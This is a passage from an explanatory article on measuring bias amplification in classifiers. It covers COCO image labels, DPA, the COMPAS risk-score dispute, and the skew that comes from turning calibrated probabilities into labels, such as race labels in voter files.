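Wang and Russakovsky tested the new formula by training models on COCO images with the people masked. With less of the person visible, gender should have less influence on the predicted objects, and the model should rely more on objects to guess gender. As expected, the score for gender's influence on objects fell from 0.0009 to −0.0051, and the score for objects' influence on gender rose from 0.0267 to 0.0491. The 2017 formula's single score rose from 0.0101 to 0.0193, which would suggest that masking people had made the model more biased overall.

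Separating the directions also exposed a side effect in Equalizer, a captioning system designed to get gendered words right. In some captions it corrected the person's gender but added stereotypical objects that were not in the picture. Wang and Russakovsky suggest that a captioning system could often just write "person"; a system that never predicts gender cannot amplify bias in the direction from objects to gender.

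The 2017 COCO model predicted a man in 75.6% of images, although men appeared in 71.2%. For their simplest result, Wang and Russakovsky changed only the threshold for predicting "man", so that the model predicted the right overall share of men.

| Version of the COCO model | Average amplification, 2017 formula |
|---|---|
| Original predictions | 0.040 |
| With corpus-level constraints | 0.021 |
| With only the gender threshold reset | 0.001 |

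Zhao and colleagues found that 87% of the COCO objects appeared more often with men, so a model that predicts "man" too often will raise the majority gender's share for most objects. Much of the average amplification could therefore come from a single badly set threshold. But the 0.001 average comes from the same formula that scored the oven in the wrong direction, and such a small average does not show that the model was right about each object.

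### Where zero agrees with accuracy

Zero amplification is a natural target for object recognition because the labels are supposed to be facts. A photograph either contains an oven or does not, and two identical photographs should have the same label. Developers therefore want a perfectly accurate model, which has zero amplification. But outcomes such as loan repayment may differ even between applicants with identical forms. This is partly why Wang and Russakovsky advise against treating a lack of amplification as proof of fairness in criminal risk prediction.

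Demographic parity would be an odd requirement here. The model would have to report ovens equally often in images of men and of women. Because ovens appear at different rates in the two sets of images, it would have to miss some real ovens or report some that aren't there. Nobody benefits from an oven label, so neither gender loses a preferred outcome when the rates differ. Zero amplification requires only that the gap in the model's labels match the gap in the images.

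The gender labels are less reliable than the object labels. They record what annotators perceived or which words people used in captions, and both datasets have only two gender categories.

Some tasks have no true labels. Wang and Russakovsky tested FitBERT, a language model that fills in blanks, on short sentences about 32 occupations. They scored how strongly an occupation influenced the model's choice of "he" or "she". For the same model output, amplification was +0.137 against a baseline of equal pronoun use, +0.037 against counts from Wikipedia, and −0.125 against US employment statistics. With the employment baseline, FitBERT appears to reduce bias, although it favored "he" overall.

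In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) warn of two conflicts that arise when a model predicts outcomes people want rather than what is in a photograph. Zero amplification rules out demographic parity, and they say negative amplification would break group calibration. The loan example supports the second claim for full predictive parity, but precision can still be equal across groups.

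### When amplification arises

That warning comes at the end of a study of what causes amplification. Researchers cannot control how strongly gender and activity go together in photographs of people, so Hall and colleagues used standard collections of small images of clothing, animals and everyday objects. They randomly divided the categories into a positive and a negative class, and created two artificial groups by inverting some of the images. They could set the base-rate gap anywhere from zero to 100 percentage points by inverting more of the negative images than the positive ones. They usually trained 20 models for each setting.

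When the data had no gap, the models showed no amplification. They consistently amplified intermediate gaps, and amplification generally grew with the gap until the gap was close to its maximum. A gap of 100 points cannot widen, and any mistake narrows it. At that gap, amplification was negative on CIFAR-100, the harder image set. Hall and colleagues suspect this happened because models sometimes failed to recognize whether an image was inverted. A separate model trained for that task was right 96% of the time.

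The main cause seems to be that a model uses group membership as a shortcut when it is easier to recognize than the thing the model is supposed to recognize. Hall and colleagues tested this in two ways:

- **Swapping the roles.** They trained models on CIFAR-100 with a base-rate gap of 60 points. Amplification was strongest early in training, when the models were accurate on images that fitted the pattern and poor on those that did not. It then declined as they learned to recognize the objects. When the researchers made inversion the class and the object the group, the models narrowed the gap early in training instead.
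- **Blending two images.** They overlaid a picture that showed the class with one that showed the group, and varied how visible each was. Models narrowed the gap when the group picture was faint. Once it made up more than half of the blend, amplification began to rise, and it became positive as the group picture grew more dominant.

Model size had a less regular effect. Hall and colleagues varied the number of layers from 8 to 110 and found that small and large models amplified bias more than those in between. A small model may have to rely on the easy signal, while a large one can learn both signals and use group membership to become more confident. More training data generally reduced amplification, but models trained on very little data also amplified less, perhaps because they had not learned the pattern.

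These results suggest that developers can reduce amplification through ordinary tuning if they know each example's group. Tuning for accuracy alone will not always find the setting with the least amplification. When Hall and colleagues varied weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small, accuracy was highest at 0.00019 and amplification was lowest at 0.00052.

They also checked whether amplification is correlated with overconfidence, meaning that a model's predictions are right less often than its probabilities imply. Overconfidence and amplification rose together among the larger models, but amplification fell as overconfidence rose among the smaller ones. So better calibration does not reliably mean less amplification, at least when calibration is measured over all images together, as it was here.

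The experiments use only two classes and two artificial groups, and an inverted image is a much clearer signal than gender in a photograph. The results show how amplification can arise, but not how much to expect in software that labels people.

### Why a score below zero is a poor objective

The amplification score can fall below zero, and a lower score is not always better. In the loan example with base rates of 60% and 40%, approving nobody in group A and everyone in group B gives the lowest possible score, −120 points, but makes 1,200 of the 2,000 decisions wrong.

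Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *OxonFair*, encountered this problem when they added bias amplification to their software toolkit, which sets a separate classifier threshold for each group. They report that directly optimizing the signed measure produces classifiers "strongly biased in a new direction". They call the measure "gamable" because a classifier can score better by giving too few positive labels to the group that has more of them in the data and too many to the other group.

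Negative scores can do harm in image labeling too. Dora Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2022), in *Men Also Do Laundry*, note that women are 52% of the people typing in imSitu. A negative score here means that the model recognizes too few women typing, which could reinforce a stereotype and reduce the visibility of women who type.

Delaney and colleagues therefore minimize the average absolute difference between each group's selection rate and its base rate, so the best possible score is zero. This measure also penalizes some errors that the signed gap misses. If the bank approved 700 people in group A and 500 in group B, the selection gap would still be 20 points and bias amplification would be zero, but each group's selection rate would be 10 points above its base rate, so the absolute score would be 10.

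The absolute score also conflicts with demographic parity. Approving 500 people from each group scores 10 points, the same as widening the gap by approving 700 and 300. A developer who minimizes this score preserves the gap in the record, which makes sense only if that gap should be preserved.

### Averages that hide errors

Errors within a group can cancel out even in the absolute version. The matched-rates rule in the loan example makes 400 mistakes, but its signed and absolute scores are both zero.

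In image labeling, errors can also cancel out across objects. When Wang and Russakovsky scored how objects influenced the prediction of gender in their unmasked COCO images, the average was 2.7 points, but baseball gloves scored +27, trucks −13 and cups −12. The average alone doesn't show how large the error on baseball gloves was. Wang and Russakovsky recommend reporting the score for each pair of group and object where this matters. They also recommend confidence intervals, because equally accurate models can differ considerably in amplification between training runs.

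In a test with handwritten digits, Dora Zhao and colleagues found that scores could cancel out completely. One artificial feature scored +0.61 points and another −0.60, for an average of about zero. Their measure uses absolute values, so opposite scores can't cancel, and it also covers combinations of labels. In imSitu, "unloading" and "indoors" each appear more often with men, but unloading indoors appears more often with women, who tend to be unloading laundry or dishes. A model can exploit such a combination even when each label on its own is balanced. In a second test with digits, the researchers balanced each feature between two groups but left one pair of features with 80% of its examples in one group. The model raised this to 92%, while all the single-feature scores were zero.

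Absolute values don't show whether a model widened a gap or narrowed it, so a developer who wants to know still needs the signed numbers.

### Measuring how predictable the labels are

Wang and Russakovsky's formula can also miss bias amplification when the data is balanced. Suppose half of the cooks in a dataset are women, and the women usually wear hairnets but the men do not. A model can learn to connect hairnets with women and cooking even though nobody has labeled them. Because the labels show no association between gender and cooking, the formula gives every pair the same sign, and the increases and decreases cancel to exactly zero.

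Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, propose directional predictability amplification. To measure gender's influence on activities, they train one small model to guess the true activity labels from gender alone, and a second to guess the classifier's predicted labels from gender alone. If the second does better, the classifier has strengthened the association. The score is

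DPA = (predictability of the classifier's labels − predictability of the true labels) ÷ (their sum)

and it always lies between −1 and 1. Because the change is relative, it counts for more when the data start with little bias. A rise in predictability from 0 to 0.05 gives a score of 1, whereas a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 gives about 0.03.

Before comparing the two, Tokas and colleagues randomly flip enough of the true labels to make them as inaccurate as the classifier's predictions. Otherwise a classifier could appear to reduce bias just by making random mistakes, which weaken any association. A DPA of zero therefore means that group membership predicts the classifier's decisions as well as it predicts the flipped labels. In the loan example, the equalized odds rule is 80% accurate and approves 560 and 440 people, an amplification of −8. Its DPA is zero, because flipping 20% of the true repayment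 labels at random would also turn 600 and 400 into about 560 and 440. The matched rates rule preserves the gap exactly, but its DPA is about +0.03 because group membership alone predicts 60% of its decisions and only 56% of the flipped labels. Demographic parity remains below zero, at about −0.07.

Tokas and colleagues tested nine image classifiers on a version of imSitu with equal numbers of men and women for every activity. Wang and Russakovsky's measure of gender's influence on activities was zero for all nine, while DPA was always positive but never above 0.004. On an unbalanced version, Wang and Russakovsky's measure was slightly negative for every classifier, and DPA was negative for five and positive for four. DPA ranked the classifiers in almost the same order as a separate test of how much the concept of gender influenced their predictions.

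Other recent work is less reassuring. In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs, to recognize 200 imSitu activities. They measured leakage, an older measure related to DPA that does not separate the two directions. It compares how well one can guess gender from the classifier's labels and from the true labels with errors added to match the classifier's accuracy. Amplification was 7.1% for CLIP without training on imSitu and 8.7% for a network trained on CLIP's output. These figures are not comparable with the 2017 ones, and whether a current classifier amplifies gender bias depends partly on the measure.

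Like the measures it is meant to replace, DPA combines all groups and labels into a net score, so opposite changes can offset each other, such as when a model strengthens the link between women and cooking but weakens the one between men and gardening. DPA is also a poor fit for selection decisions. Tokas and colleagues give the example of an employer that hires 50 of 200 men and 25 of 100 women. Both hiring rates are 25%, so there is no base-rate gap, but the data count as biased under DPA because the four combinations of gender and outcome are not equally common. For hiring, they recommend Wang and Russakovsky's measure instead.

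## The COMPAS risk score

In a criminal court, the preferred outcome can be a low-risk rating. COMPAS, a tool sold by Northpointe, scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The scores come from 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. Northpointe keeps the exact formula secret. Fairness researchers have used COMPAS as a test case since 2016, when ProPublica's news investigation *Machine Bias* accused it of bias against Black defendants. ProPublica reported that such scores inform decisions about who can go free at every stage of the justice system, from setting bond onward.

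### The 2016 dispute

ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. The scores run from 1 to 10, and COMPAS labels 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* combines medium and high into one "higher risk" category, because Northpointe's guide says that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. The reporters then searched public records for new arrests within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. They matched people to records by name and date of birth, and a check of 400 random cases found that about 4% of the matches were wrong.

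Among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of Black defendants had a higher-risk rating, compared with 23% of White defendants. Among defendants with a new arrest, 48% of White defendants had a low-risk rating, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

Northpointe rejected the analysis in a July 2016 reply that defended the tool on the grounds of predictive parity. ProPublica's own figures give this defense some support. Among defendants rated higher-risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants were arrested again, so a higher-risk rating corresponded to roughly the same likelihood of rearrest in both groups.

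### Amplification in the published table

ProPublica's two-year table covers 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants. In terms of the loan example, a low-risk rating corresponds to receiving the loan, and having no new arrest corresponds to repaying it. White defendants are then the advantaged group.

| Measure | White | Black | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest (base rate) | 60.6% | 48.6% | 12.1 |
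| Rated low-risk (selection rate) | 65.2% | 41.2% | 24.0 |
| No new arrest, among people rated low-risk (precision) | 71.2% | 65.0% | 6.1 |
| No new arrest, among people rated higher-risk | 40.9% | 37.0% | 3.8 |
| Rated low-risk, among people with no new arrest (true-positive rate) | 76.5% | 55.2% | 21.4 |
| Rated low-risk, among people with a new arrest (false-positive rate) | 47.7% | 28.0% | 19.7 |

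The gap in ratings is about twice the gap in the record, with a bias amplification of +12 points. This amplification comes from errors within each group. COMPAS wrongly gave a low-risk rating to 18.8% of White defendants and wrongly withheld one from 14.2%, a net error of 4.6 points in their favor. For Black defendants, the figures were 14.4% and 21.8%, a net error of 7.4 points against them.

The result does not depend much on the sample. The documentation for Responsibly, a software toolkit for auditing fairness, uses a smaller ProPublica sample of 3,175 Black and 2,103 White defendants. In that sample, the gap is 13.2 points in the record and 24.5 points in the ratings, an amplification of +11.3.

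A more serious problem is that ProPublica counted too many rearrests. It dropped people it could not follow for two years, but kept some of them if they had already been rearrested. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects this and puts the overall two-year rearrest rate at 36.2%, compared with 45.1% in ProPublica's data. The correction changes the precision figures but has little effect on the error rates. If the overcount was proportionally the same in both groups, the corrected amplification is still between 12 and 13 points.

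COMPAS's separate score for violent crime widens the gap further. In ProPublica's table for that score, 13.9% of Black and 9.1% of White defendants had a new arrest for a violent crime, but 41.4% and 20.2% had a higher-risk rating. The gap grew from 4.8 points in new arrests to 21.2 points in the ratings, an amplification of +16.4. The low-risk ratings were almost equally reliable, since 91% of Black and 93% of White defendants with that rating had no new violent arrest, so an auditor who looked only at those ratings would find little wrong.

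### Why another analysis found almost no amplification

Wang and Russakovsky also measured bias amplification in COMPAS and report that it was close to zero at almost every threshold. Their values are smaller partly because their measure is half the bias amplification used here. On their scale, ProPublica's table gives 6 points, or 0.06, and the smaller sample gives 5.6 points.

Amplification also depends on the threshold. If a court set the threshold so that everyone was rated high risk, or everyone low risk, the rating gap would be zero and amplification would be −12 points, or −0.06 when halved. The halved measure is +0.06 at ProPublica's cutoff, which lies between these extremes, so it is near zero at some thresholds on either side of that cutoff.

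Wang and Russakovsky plot their results instead of listing them, so the figures can't be reconciled exactly. The remaining disagreement may be only about what counts as close to zero. A value of 0.06 means that the ratings doubled the recorded gap, but it looks small next to the disparity in wrongful higher-risk ratings, which is 0.21 at the same cutoff.

They say the low amplification is expected because Northpointe designed the score to be calibrated by group. This explanation is weak, because calibrated scores can still produce a large gap in ratings between groups once a court applies a threshold. Their advice not to treat low amplification as proof of fairness is still sound, and the table adds support for it.

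### Why no tool could pass both tests

ProPublica wanted equal error rates and Northpointe wanted equal precision. Chouldechova's theorem shows that an imperfect tool generally cannot provide both when base rates differ, and the Broward County figures show why.

Suppose a tool is equally reliable for Black and White defendants, in that 62% of the people it flags as higher-risk in each group have a new arrest. Suppose it also flags 65% of the people in each group who have a new arrest. Among 1,000 Black defendants, about 514 would have a new arrest, and the tool would flag 334 of them. Because 38% of its flags are wrong, it would also flag about 205 of the 486 people with no new arrest, or 42%. Among 1,000 White defendants, 394 would have a new arrest. The tool would flag 256 of them, along with 157 of the 606 others, or 26%.

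The actual rates were 45% and 23%, so about three quarters of the disparity ProPublica reported would appear in any tool that met these two conditions. Northpointe could not have removed the disparity without giving up one of the conditions, though that doesn't make the disparity acceptable.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores with any number of values. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, give a short geometric version of the proof. If risk scores are calibrated within a group, the risk wrongly assigned to people who stay out of trouble must balance the risk wrongly left off people who do not:

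(1 − rearrest rate) × average score of people with no new arrest = rearrest rate × average shortfall from 100% of people with a new arrest

If the score is calibrated for Black defendants, whose rearrest rate is 51.4%, the average score of those later rearrested falls short of 100% by 0.94 times the average score of those who are not. For White defendants, whose rate is 39.4%, the multiple is 1.54. Equal errors would require both averages to be the same for Black and White defendants, which is possible only if everyone who is later rearrested has a score of 100% and everyone else has a score of zero.

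### Keeping calibration and one equal error rate

A designer might settle for calibration and only one equal error rate. Pleiss and colleagues show that this is sometimes possible, but their method is unattractive because it makes the scores less informative. The designer takes the group with the lower error rate and replaces the scores of some randomly chosen members with the group's average score. The scores stay calibrated because a random sample of the group has the group's base rate.

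For example, suppose the bank in the loan example has calibrated scores of 90% and 10%. People who would default have an average score of 22.5% in group A and 15% in group B. To make these averages equal, the bank replaces the scores of a random 30% of group B with 40%, the group's base rate. Defaulters in both groups now average 22.5%. But the average for repayers in group B drops from 77.5% to 66.3%, while the average for repayers in group A stays at 85%. The gap between the two groups' repayers grows from 7.5 points to almost 19.

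Pleiss and colleagues prove that if the original scores are the best available, no other method does better. They still object to the method because it makes predictions worse for one group without improving them for the other, and because it ignores information about people chosen at random. They also prove that equalizing a second combination of errors as well would require perfect prediction.

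On the COMPAS data, even this compromise was impossible. Suppose each rating in ProPublica's table is converted to a score equal to the rearrest rate for that rating in the defendant's own group. Among defendants with no new arrest, the average score is then 47.5% for Black defendants and 35.9% for White defendants. Replacing White defendants' scores with their group's average can raise the 35.9% only to 39.4%, even if every White defendant's score is replaced, which is still below 47.5%.

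The compromise was feasible in two other experiments. When Pleiss and colleagues predicted income and equalized one error rate between men and women, the other error rate became less equal. When they predicted heart disease and equalized a weighted combination of both error rates between age groups, the adjustment added little error, but the original scores were already almost equal on that measure. They suggest that practitioners may do better to choose either calibration or equal error rates, and to collect better data on the group with more errors.

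### How the violations trade off

The theorems say that some violation is unavoidable but not how large it must be. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, answer this with an equation:

miscalibration + error imbalance = mean squared error × difference in group shares

It holds for any forecast that is calibrated for the whole population, and a yes-or-no rating can be turned into such a forecast. Among Black and White defendants together, 61.9% of those rated higher-risk and 31.8% of those rated low-risk had a new arrest, according to ProPublica's table. Using these percentages as forecasts gives a mean squared error of 0.226. Black defendants are 66.3% of the people with a new arrest and 54.7% of those without, a difference of 0.116. Multiplying this difference by the mean squared error gives 0.0263, which Elzayn and Goldin call the total unfairness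 budget.

The two terms on the left divide this budget:

- **Miscalibration** adds up the differences in rearrest rates between Black and White defendants with the same rating. The weights depend on how many people have that rating and how evenly the groups are mixed. The low-risk rating contributes 0.061 × 0.127 and the higher-risk rating 0.038 × 0.100, for a total of 0.0116.
- **Error imbalance** adds up the differences in ratings between Black and White defendants with the same outcome, again with weights, and multiplies the sum by the difference between the two forecasts. This gives (0.197 × 0.104 + 0.214 × 0.132) × 0.301, or 0.0147.

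Miscalibration therefore accounts for 44% of COMPAS's budget, and error imbalance accounts for the other 56%. COMPAS does not fully satisfy either Northpointe's test or ProPublica's, although the differences in precision look much smaller than the differences in error rates.

The identity also shows that reducing bias amplification would increase miscalibration here. A step in its proof implies that miscalibration equals the base-rate gap minus the gap in average forecasts, multiplied by the two groups' shares of the population. If a designer narrowed the rating gap, the gap in average forecasts would also narrow, and miscalibration would rise. The table below assumes that the overall number of people with each rating and the overall rearrest rate for each rating stay the same, so the budget is 0.0263 in every row.

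| Rule | Rating gap (points) | Amplification (points) | Miscalibration, share of budget | Error imbalance, share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full predictive parity | 40.1 | +28.1 | 0% | 100% |
| COMPAS as published | 24.0 | +12.0 | 44% | 56% |
| Zero amplification | 12.1 | 0 | 77% | 23% |
| Equalized odds | 3.6 | −8.4 | 100% | 0% |
| Demographic parity | 0 | −12.1 | 110% | −10% |

Removing one point of amplification moves about 2.7% of the budget from error imbalance to miscalibration. Under demographic parity, error imbalance becomes negative because White defendants, on balance, get harsher ratings than Black defendants with the same outcome. Satisfying Northpointe's test completely at this level of accuracy would require a rating gap of 40 points, up from 24.

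A more accurate tool would have a smaller budget, which is why Elzayn and Goldin describe accuracy and fairness as complements. In their experiments on COMPAS data, the budget shrank as they gave models more information. Standard fairness methods mostly replaced one violation with another, and often increased the budget by making predictions worse. At ProPublica's cutoff, COMPAS reduces the budget by only about 9% compared with giving everyone the same forecast.

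The budget is a net figure, however. Violations in opposite directions cancel, so the total can be small even when individual violations are large. Elzayn and Goldin also acknowledge that their measures can miss unfairness caused by mismeasured outcomes.

### Whether the recorded gap is a fair baseline

All of the figures above count a new arrest as a new crime. But some people commit crimes without being caught, and the police may catch members of one group more often.

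Suppose that 60% of both groups actually reoffended. The rearrest rates in the table would then mean that police arrested 86% of Black reoffenders but only 66% of White reoffenders. A tool with zero amplification would still rate 60.6% of White and 48.6% of Black defendants as low risk, reproducing a gap that exists only in the arrest records.

Calibration would be misleading too. If a reoffender's chance of arrest did not depend on their rating, 90% of White defendants and 73% of Black defendants rated higher-risk would really have reoffended. The recorded figures are 59% and 63%. In the recorded data, a higher-risk rating is slightly too lenient on Black defendants, but in this scenario it would be much too harsh on them.

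The evidence does not show how close Broward County is to this scenario. Yeom and Tschantz cite data on marijuana arrests in New York City as evidence that police arrest Black Americans more often than White Americans for the same crime. That is a reason to suspect the records, but the data cover one offense in another city. ProPublica's review of earlier research describes a 2013 study of a different risk tool, in which the researchers noted that racial disparities appeared more consistently in the United States than in Canada and suggested that bias in the justice system might distort measured recidivism. The review also describes a 2016 study of 34,000 federal offenders, which found higher average scores for Black offenders but concluded that bias was not the reason.

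Yeom and Tschantz argue that the right target is demographic parity if the groups truly reoffend at the same rate, and equalized odds if the records are accurate. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly, so they also propose a family of assumptions between the two.

In this family, α is the real gap as a fraction of the recorded gap, and it ranges from 0 to 1. The matching test requires the rating gap to be at most α times the recorded gap. The limit on bias amplification is therefore zero when α is 1 and becomes more negative as α falls.

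| Assumption about the 12.1-point recorded gap | α | Largest rating gap allowed (points) | Amplification at that limit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it is real | 1 | 12.1 | 0 |
| Half of it is real | 0.5 | 6.0 | −6.0 |
| None of it is real | 0 | 0 | −12.1 |

The COMPAS ratings, with a gap of 24 points, fail this test for every value of α. People who accept Yeom and Tschantz's test can therefore agree that the ratings widen the gap too much, even if they disagree about how far to trust arrest records. Northpointe could reply that the test does not account for whether a rating is equally reliable in both groups, and that a less accurate tool needs a wider gap to be equally reliable. A critic could also argue that the records understate the real gap, which would require an α above 1. Justifying a 24-point gap this way would require a real gap about twice the recorded one.

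A wrong α causes problems whether it is too high or too low. If half of the gap is real and a court assumes that all of it is, the court will accept a rating gap 6 points larger than the real one. If the whole gap is real and the court insists on parity, accuracy averaged over the two groups cannot exceed 94%. COMPAS was far below that limit. Its predictions at this cutoff were correct for 64% of Black defendants and 67% of White defendants.

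Data on ratings and arrests cannot determine α, because they don't show who actually reoffended. Yeom and Tschantz leave its value to social research and public dialogue. Wang and Russakovsky raise a different objection to using the record as a target. They argue that a person's risk of reoffending can change, and that using a tool that assumes it is fixed misses a chance to reduce it.

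## A calibrated score turned into yes-or-no labels

ProPublica reported disparities in COMPAS ratings, which come from dividing the scores into low and higher risk. Dividing scores this way can turn a small gap into a large one. *Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) illustrates this with a hypothetical company that had hired 51% of male applicants and 49% of female applicants. The company trains software on those records, and only gender helps predict the outcome. The best possible score is then 51% for every man and 49% for every woman.

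The score is calibrated by group because 51% of the men and 49% of the women were in fact hired. But if the company now hires everyone who scores at least 50%, it will hire every man and no women, and the gap in hiring rates will grow from 2 percentage points to 100.

No other rule matches the past decisions more often than the cutoff, which matches 51% of them. A lottery that hired 51% of men and 49% of women would match 50.02%. Compared with the lottery, the cutoff is about one percentage point more accurate, but it widens the gap between men's and women's hiring rates by 98 points.

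Plecko and Bareinboim separate the old gap from the new one with a quantity they call the margin complement:

margin complement = decision − score

A hire counts as 1 and a rejection as 0. The margin complement is the decision minus the score, so it is 1 − 0.51 = 0.49 for each man and 0 − 0.49 = −0.49 for each woman. The gap in decisions is the gap in average scores plus the gap in average margin complements, which here is 2 + 98 = 100 points. The 2 points come from the record, and the cutoff adds the other 98. When a score is calibrated by group, the gap in average scores equals the base-rate gap, so the part the cutoff adds equals the bias amplification.

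A cutoff can also narrow a gap. If everyone in one group scored 60% and everyone in another scored 90%, a cutoff of 50% would select everyone in both groups, and the 30-point gap would disappear.

### Which guarantees survive a cutoff

Plecko and Bareinboim write that a cutoff can destroy demographic parity as well as calibration. Benger and Ligett write that a cutoff always preserves parity and equalized odds if the score already has them. They disagree because they define parity for a score differently. If the same share of each group receives each score, every cutoff selects the same share of each group. If only the average scores match, a cutoff may select different shares. For example, half of group A could score 30% and half 70%, while everyone in group B scores 50%. Both groups average 50%, but a cutoff of 60% selects half of group A and nobody in group B.

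Calibration has no such protection, even in its strictest form. The bank in the loan example could use a calibrated score with three values. In group A, 500 applicants score 90%, 250 score 50% and 250 score 10%. In group B, the numbers are 250, 250 and 500. The base rates are still 60% and 40%. The bank approves everyone at 90% and refuses everyone at 10%, so it only has to decide about the applicants at 50%. Half of them will repay, so the bank should expect 400 mistakes in total whatever it decides.

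| Rule | Share of 50% scorers approved in A, B | Approved in A, B | Amplification (points) | Share of approved who repay in A, B | Share of refused who would have repaid in A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cutoff at 50% | 100%, 100% | 750, 500 | +5 | 76.7%, 70% | 10%, 10% |
| Full predictive parity | 67%, 33% | 667, 333 | +13.3 | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% |
| Zero amplification | 40%, 60% | 600, 400 | 0 | 83.3%, 75% | 25%, 16.7% |
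| Equalized odds | 24%, 76% | 560, 440 | −8 | 85.7%, 72.7% | 27.3%, 14.3% |
| Demographic parity | 0%, 100% | 500, 500 | −20 | 90%, 70% | 30%, 10% |

The score is calibrated and accuracy is the same in every row, so only the treatment of the applicants in the middle changes. Full predictive parity favors group A's middle applicants over group B's, and zero amplification does the reverse, although all of them are equally likely to repay. A bank that uses one cutoff for everybody achieves neither target.

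Benger and Ligett show how to find the most accurate rule with full predictive parity for any calibrated score that has a finite number of values. As in this example, the rule may use a different cutoff for each group and a lottery among people who score exactly at the cutoff. With other scores, the bank may also have to decide some cases in one group at random, regardless of score. An applicant might reasonably object to losing a loan in a lottery whose odds depend on group membership.

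### A gap where there was none

Calibration determines the gap in average scores between groups, but Yeom and Tschantz give an example in which this does little to limit decisions. In their example, the groups have equal base rates, so their average calibrated scores are also equal.

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, and half of each group will repay a loan. Everyone in group B scores 50%. In group A, 20 people who will default score zero, and the other 980 score 51%. The score is calibrated because 500 of those 980 people will repay, which is about 51%. The average score is 50% in both groups. If a bank approves only people who score above 50%, it approves 98% of group A and nobody in group B. Apart from identifying the 20 defaulters, the score gives no information about who will repay. If only two defaulters scored zero, the rest of group A would score 50.1%, and the bank would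 approve 99.8% of the group.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) goes further, proving that for scores that vary smoothly, the gap in average scores and the gap in decisions can differ by almost 100 points, and no fixed conversion factor turns one into the other. A developer who penalizes the gap in average scores during training may therefore do little about the gap in decisions. The suggested alternative is to penalize a gap calculated with a steep curve instead of a cutoff, so that someone just above 50% counts as slightly more than half selected. This gap stays close to the actual gap in decisions if the curve is steep enough and scores do not bunch too tightly around the cutoff.

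### Race labels in a commercial voter file

Real scores are rarely as uninformative as these, but the same effect appears in data that American campaigns and researchers use widely. Many states do not publish voters' race, so data vendors estimate it. *Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2025) examines a file of 261,547,234 records from the vendor TargetSmart, covering every state and Washington, DC. For each voter, the file gives a probability for each of five racial or ethnic categories and usually a single label, which is the category with the highest probability. TargetSmart left about 3% of the North Carolina voters in the study without a label, and the researchers gave them the most likely one too.

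Race is the label the software predicts here, whereas in lending it defines the groups whose members are given or denied loans. Nobody receives a preferred outcome, but turning scores into labels increases the share of people with the majority label. If 1,000 voters each have a 60% chance of being White and a 40% chance of being Black, about 400 are Black, but all 1,000 get the label "White".

North Carolina asks voters for their race when they register, so Dong and colleagues could check the labels of 6.4 million people there against their own answers. The group shares, in percent of those voters, were:

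| Source | African-American | Hispanic | Asian | Native American | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters' own answers | 22.7 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 71.4 |
| Sum of the vendor's probabilities | 19.0 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 74.4 |
| Most likely label | 16.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 78.9 |

Dong and colleagues report that the labels undercount African-American voters by 28.2%. They attribute 16.3 of the 28.2 to miscalibration, meaning that the probabilities themselves were too low, and 11.9 to discretization, the step from probabilities to labels. The paper's abstract gives the total as "28.2% points", but the tables in the *Supplementary Material for “Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction”* show that all three figures are percentages of the roughly 1.45 million voters who identified themselves as African-American. The undercount is therefore roughly 408,000 people, and discretization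 accounts for about 172,000 of them. As a share of all voters, the undercount is 6.4 percentage points, 3.7 from miscalibration and 2.7 from discretization.

The two errors can be in opposite directions. The probabilities overestimate the number of Native American voters by 64%, but the labels underestimate it by about a third. Turning probabilities into labels undercounts small groups the most because their members rarely have a name and address that make that group the most likely one.

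Discretization reduced the count of voters of color in 48 of the 50 states, compared with the sum of the vendor's probabilities. The labels inflated the Asian share in Hawaii and the African-American share in Washington, DC, because those are the largest groups there. New Mexico was the only place where the labels understated the largest group. So the rule usually favors whichever group is most common, rather than White voters as such.

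The same thing happens within states. A Black voter in a mostly White area gets a higher probability of being White than someone with the same name in a mostly Black area, and turning that probability into a label discards the remaining chance that the voter is Black. In many North Carolina counties, very few voters are labeled as people of color. An auditor who relied on these labels would have trouble finding Black residents where they are a small minority, which may be where discrimination is worst.

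*ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) found a similar pattern in Florida using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), the standard way of estimating race from surnames and addresses. Assigning each voter the most likely race overstated the White share of the electorate by 5.8 points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities instead understated the White share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8.

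### Why calibration cannot prevent the skew

Better probabilities would have removed most of the African-American undercount in North Carolina. They would not necessarily have removed the rest, which Dong and colleagues prove with a limit that holds for any calibrated model. The share of voters given a label can exceed the average probability for that label by at most the model's average error. This error is one minus the probability the model gave to a voter's true category, averaged over all voters.

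Some models reach the limit. If every voter were equally likely to be Black or White and the vendor broke every tie by choosing "White", the White share would be 50 percentage points too high and the average error would be 50%. With perfect prediction, the error is zero, so the labels are all correct.

Under the theorem, an imperfect model can still produce correct totals. If half of the voters had an 80% chance of being White and the other half had a 20% chance, a fifth of the labels would be wrong, but the totals would be correct because the mistakes would cancel. Among calibrated models, however, only a perfect one guarantees correct totals.

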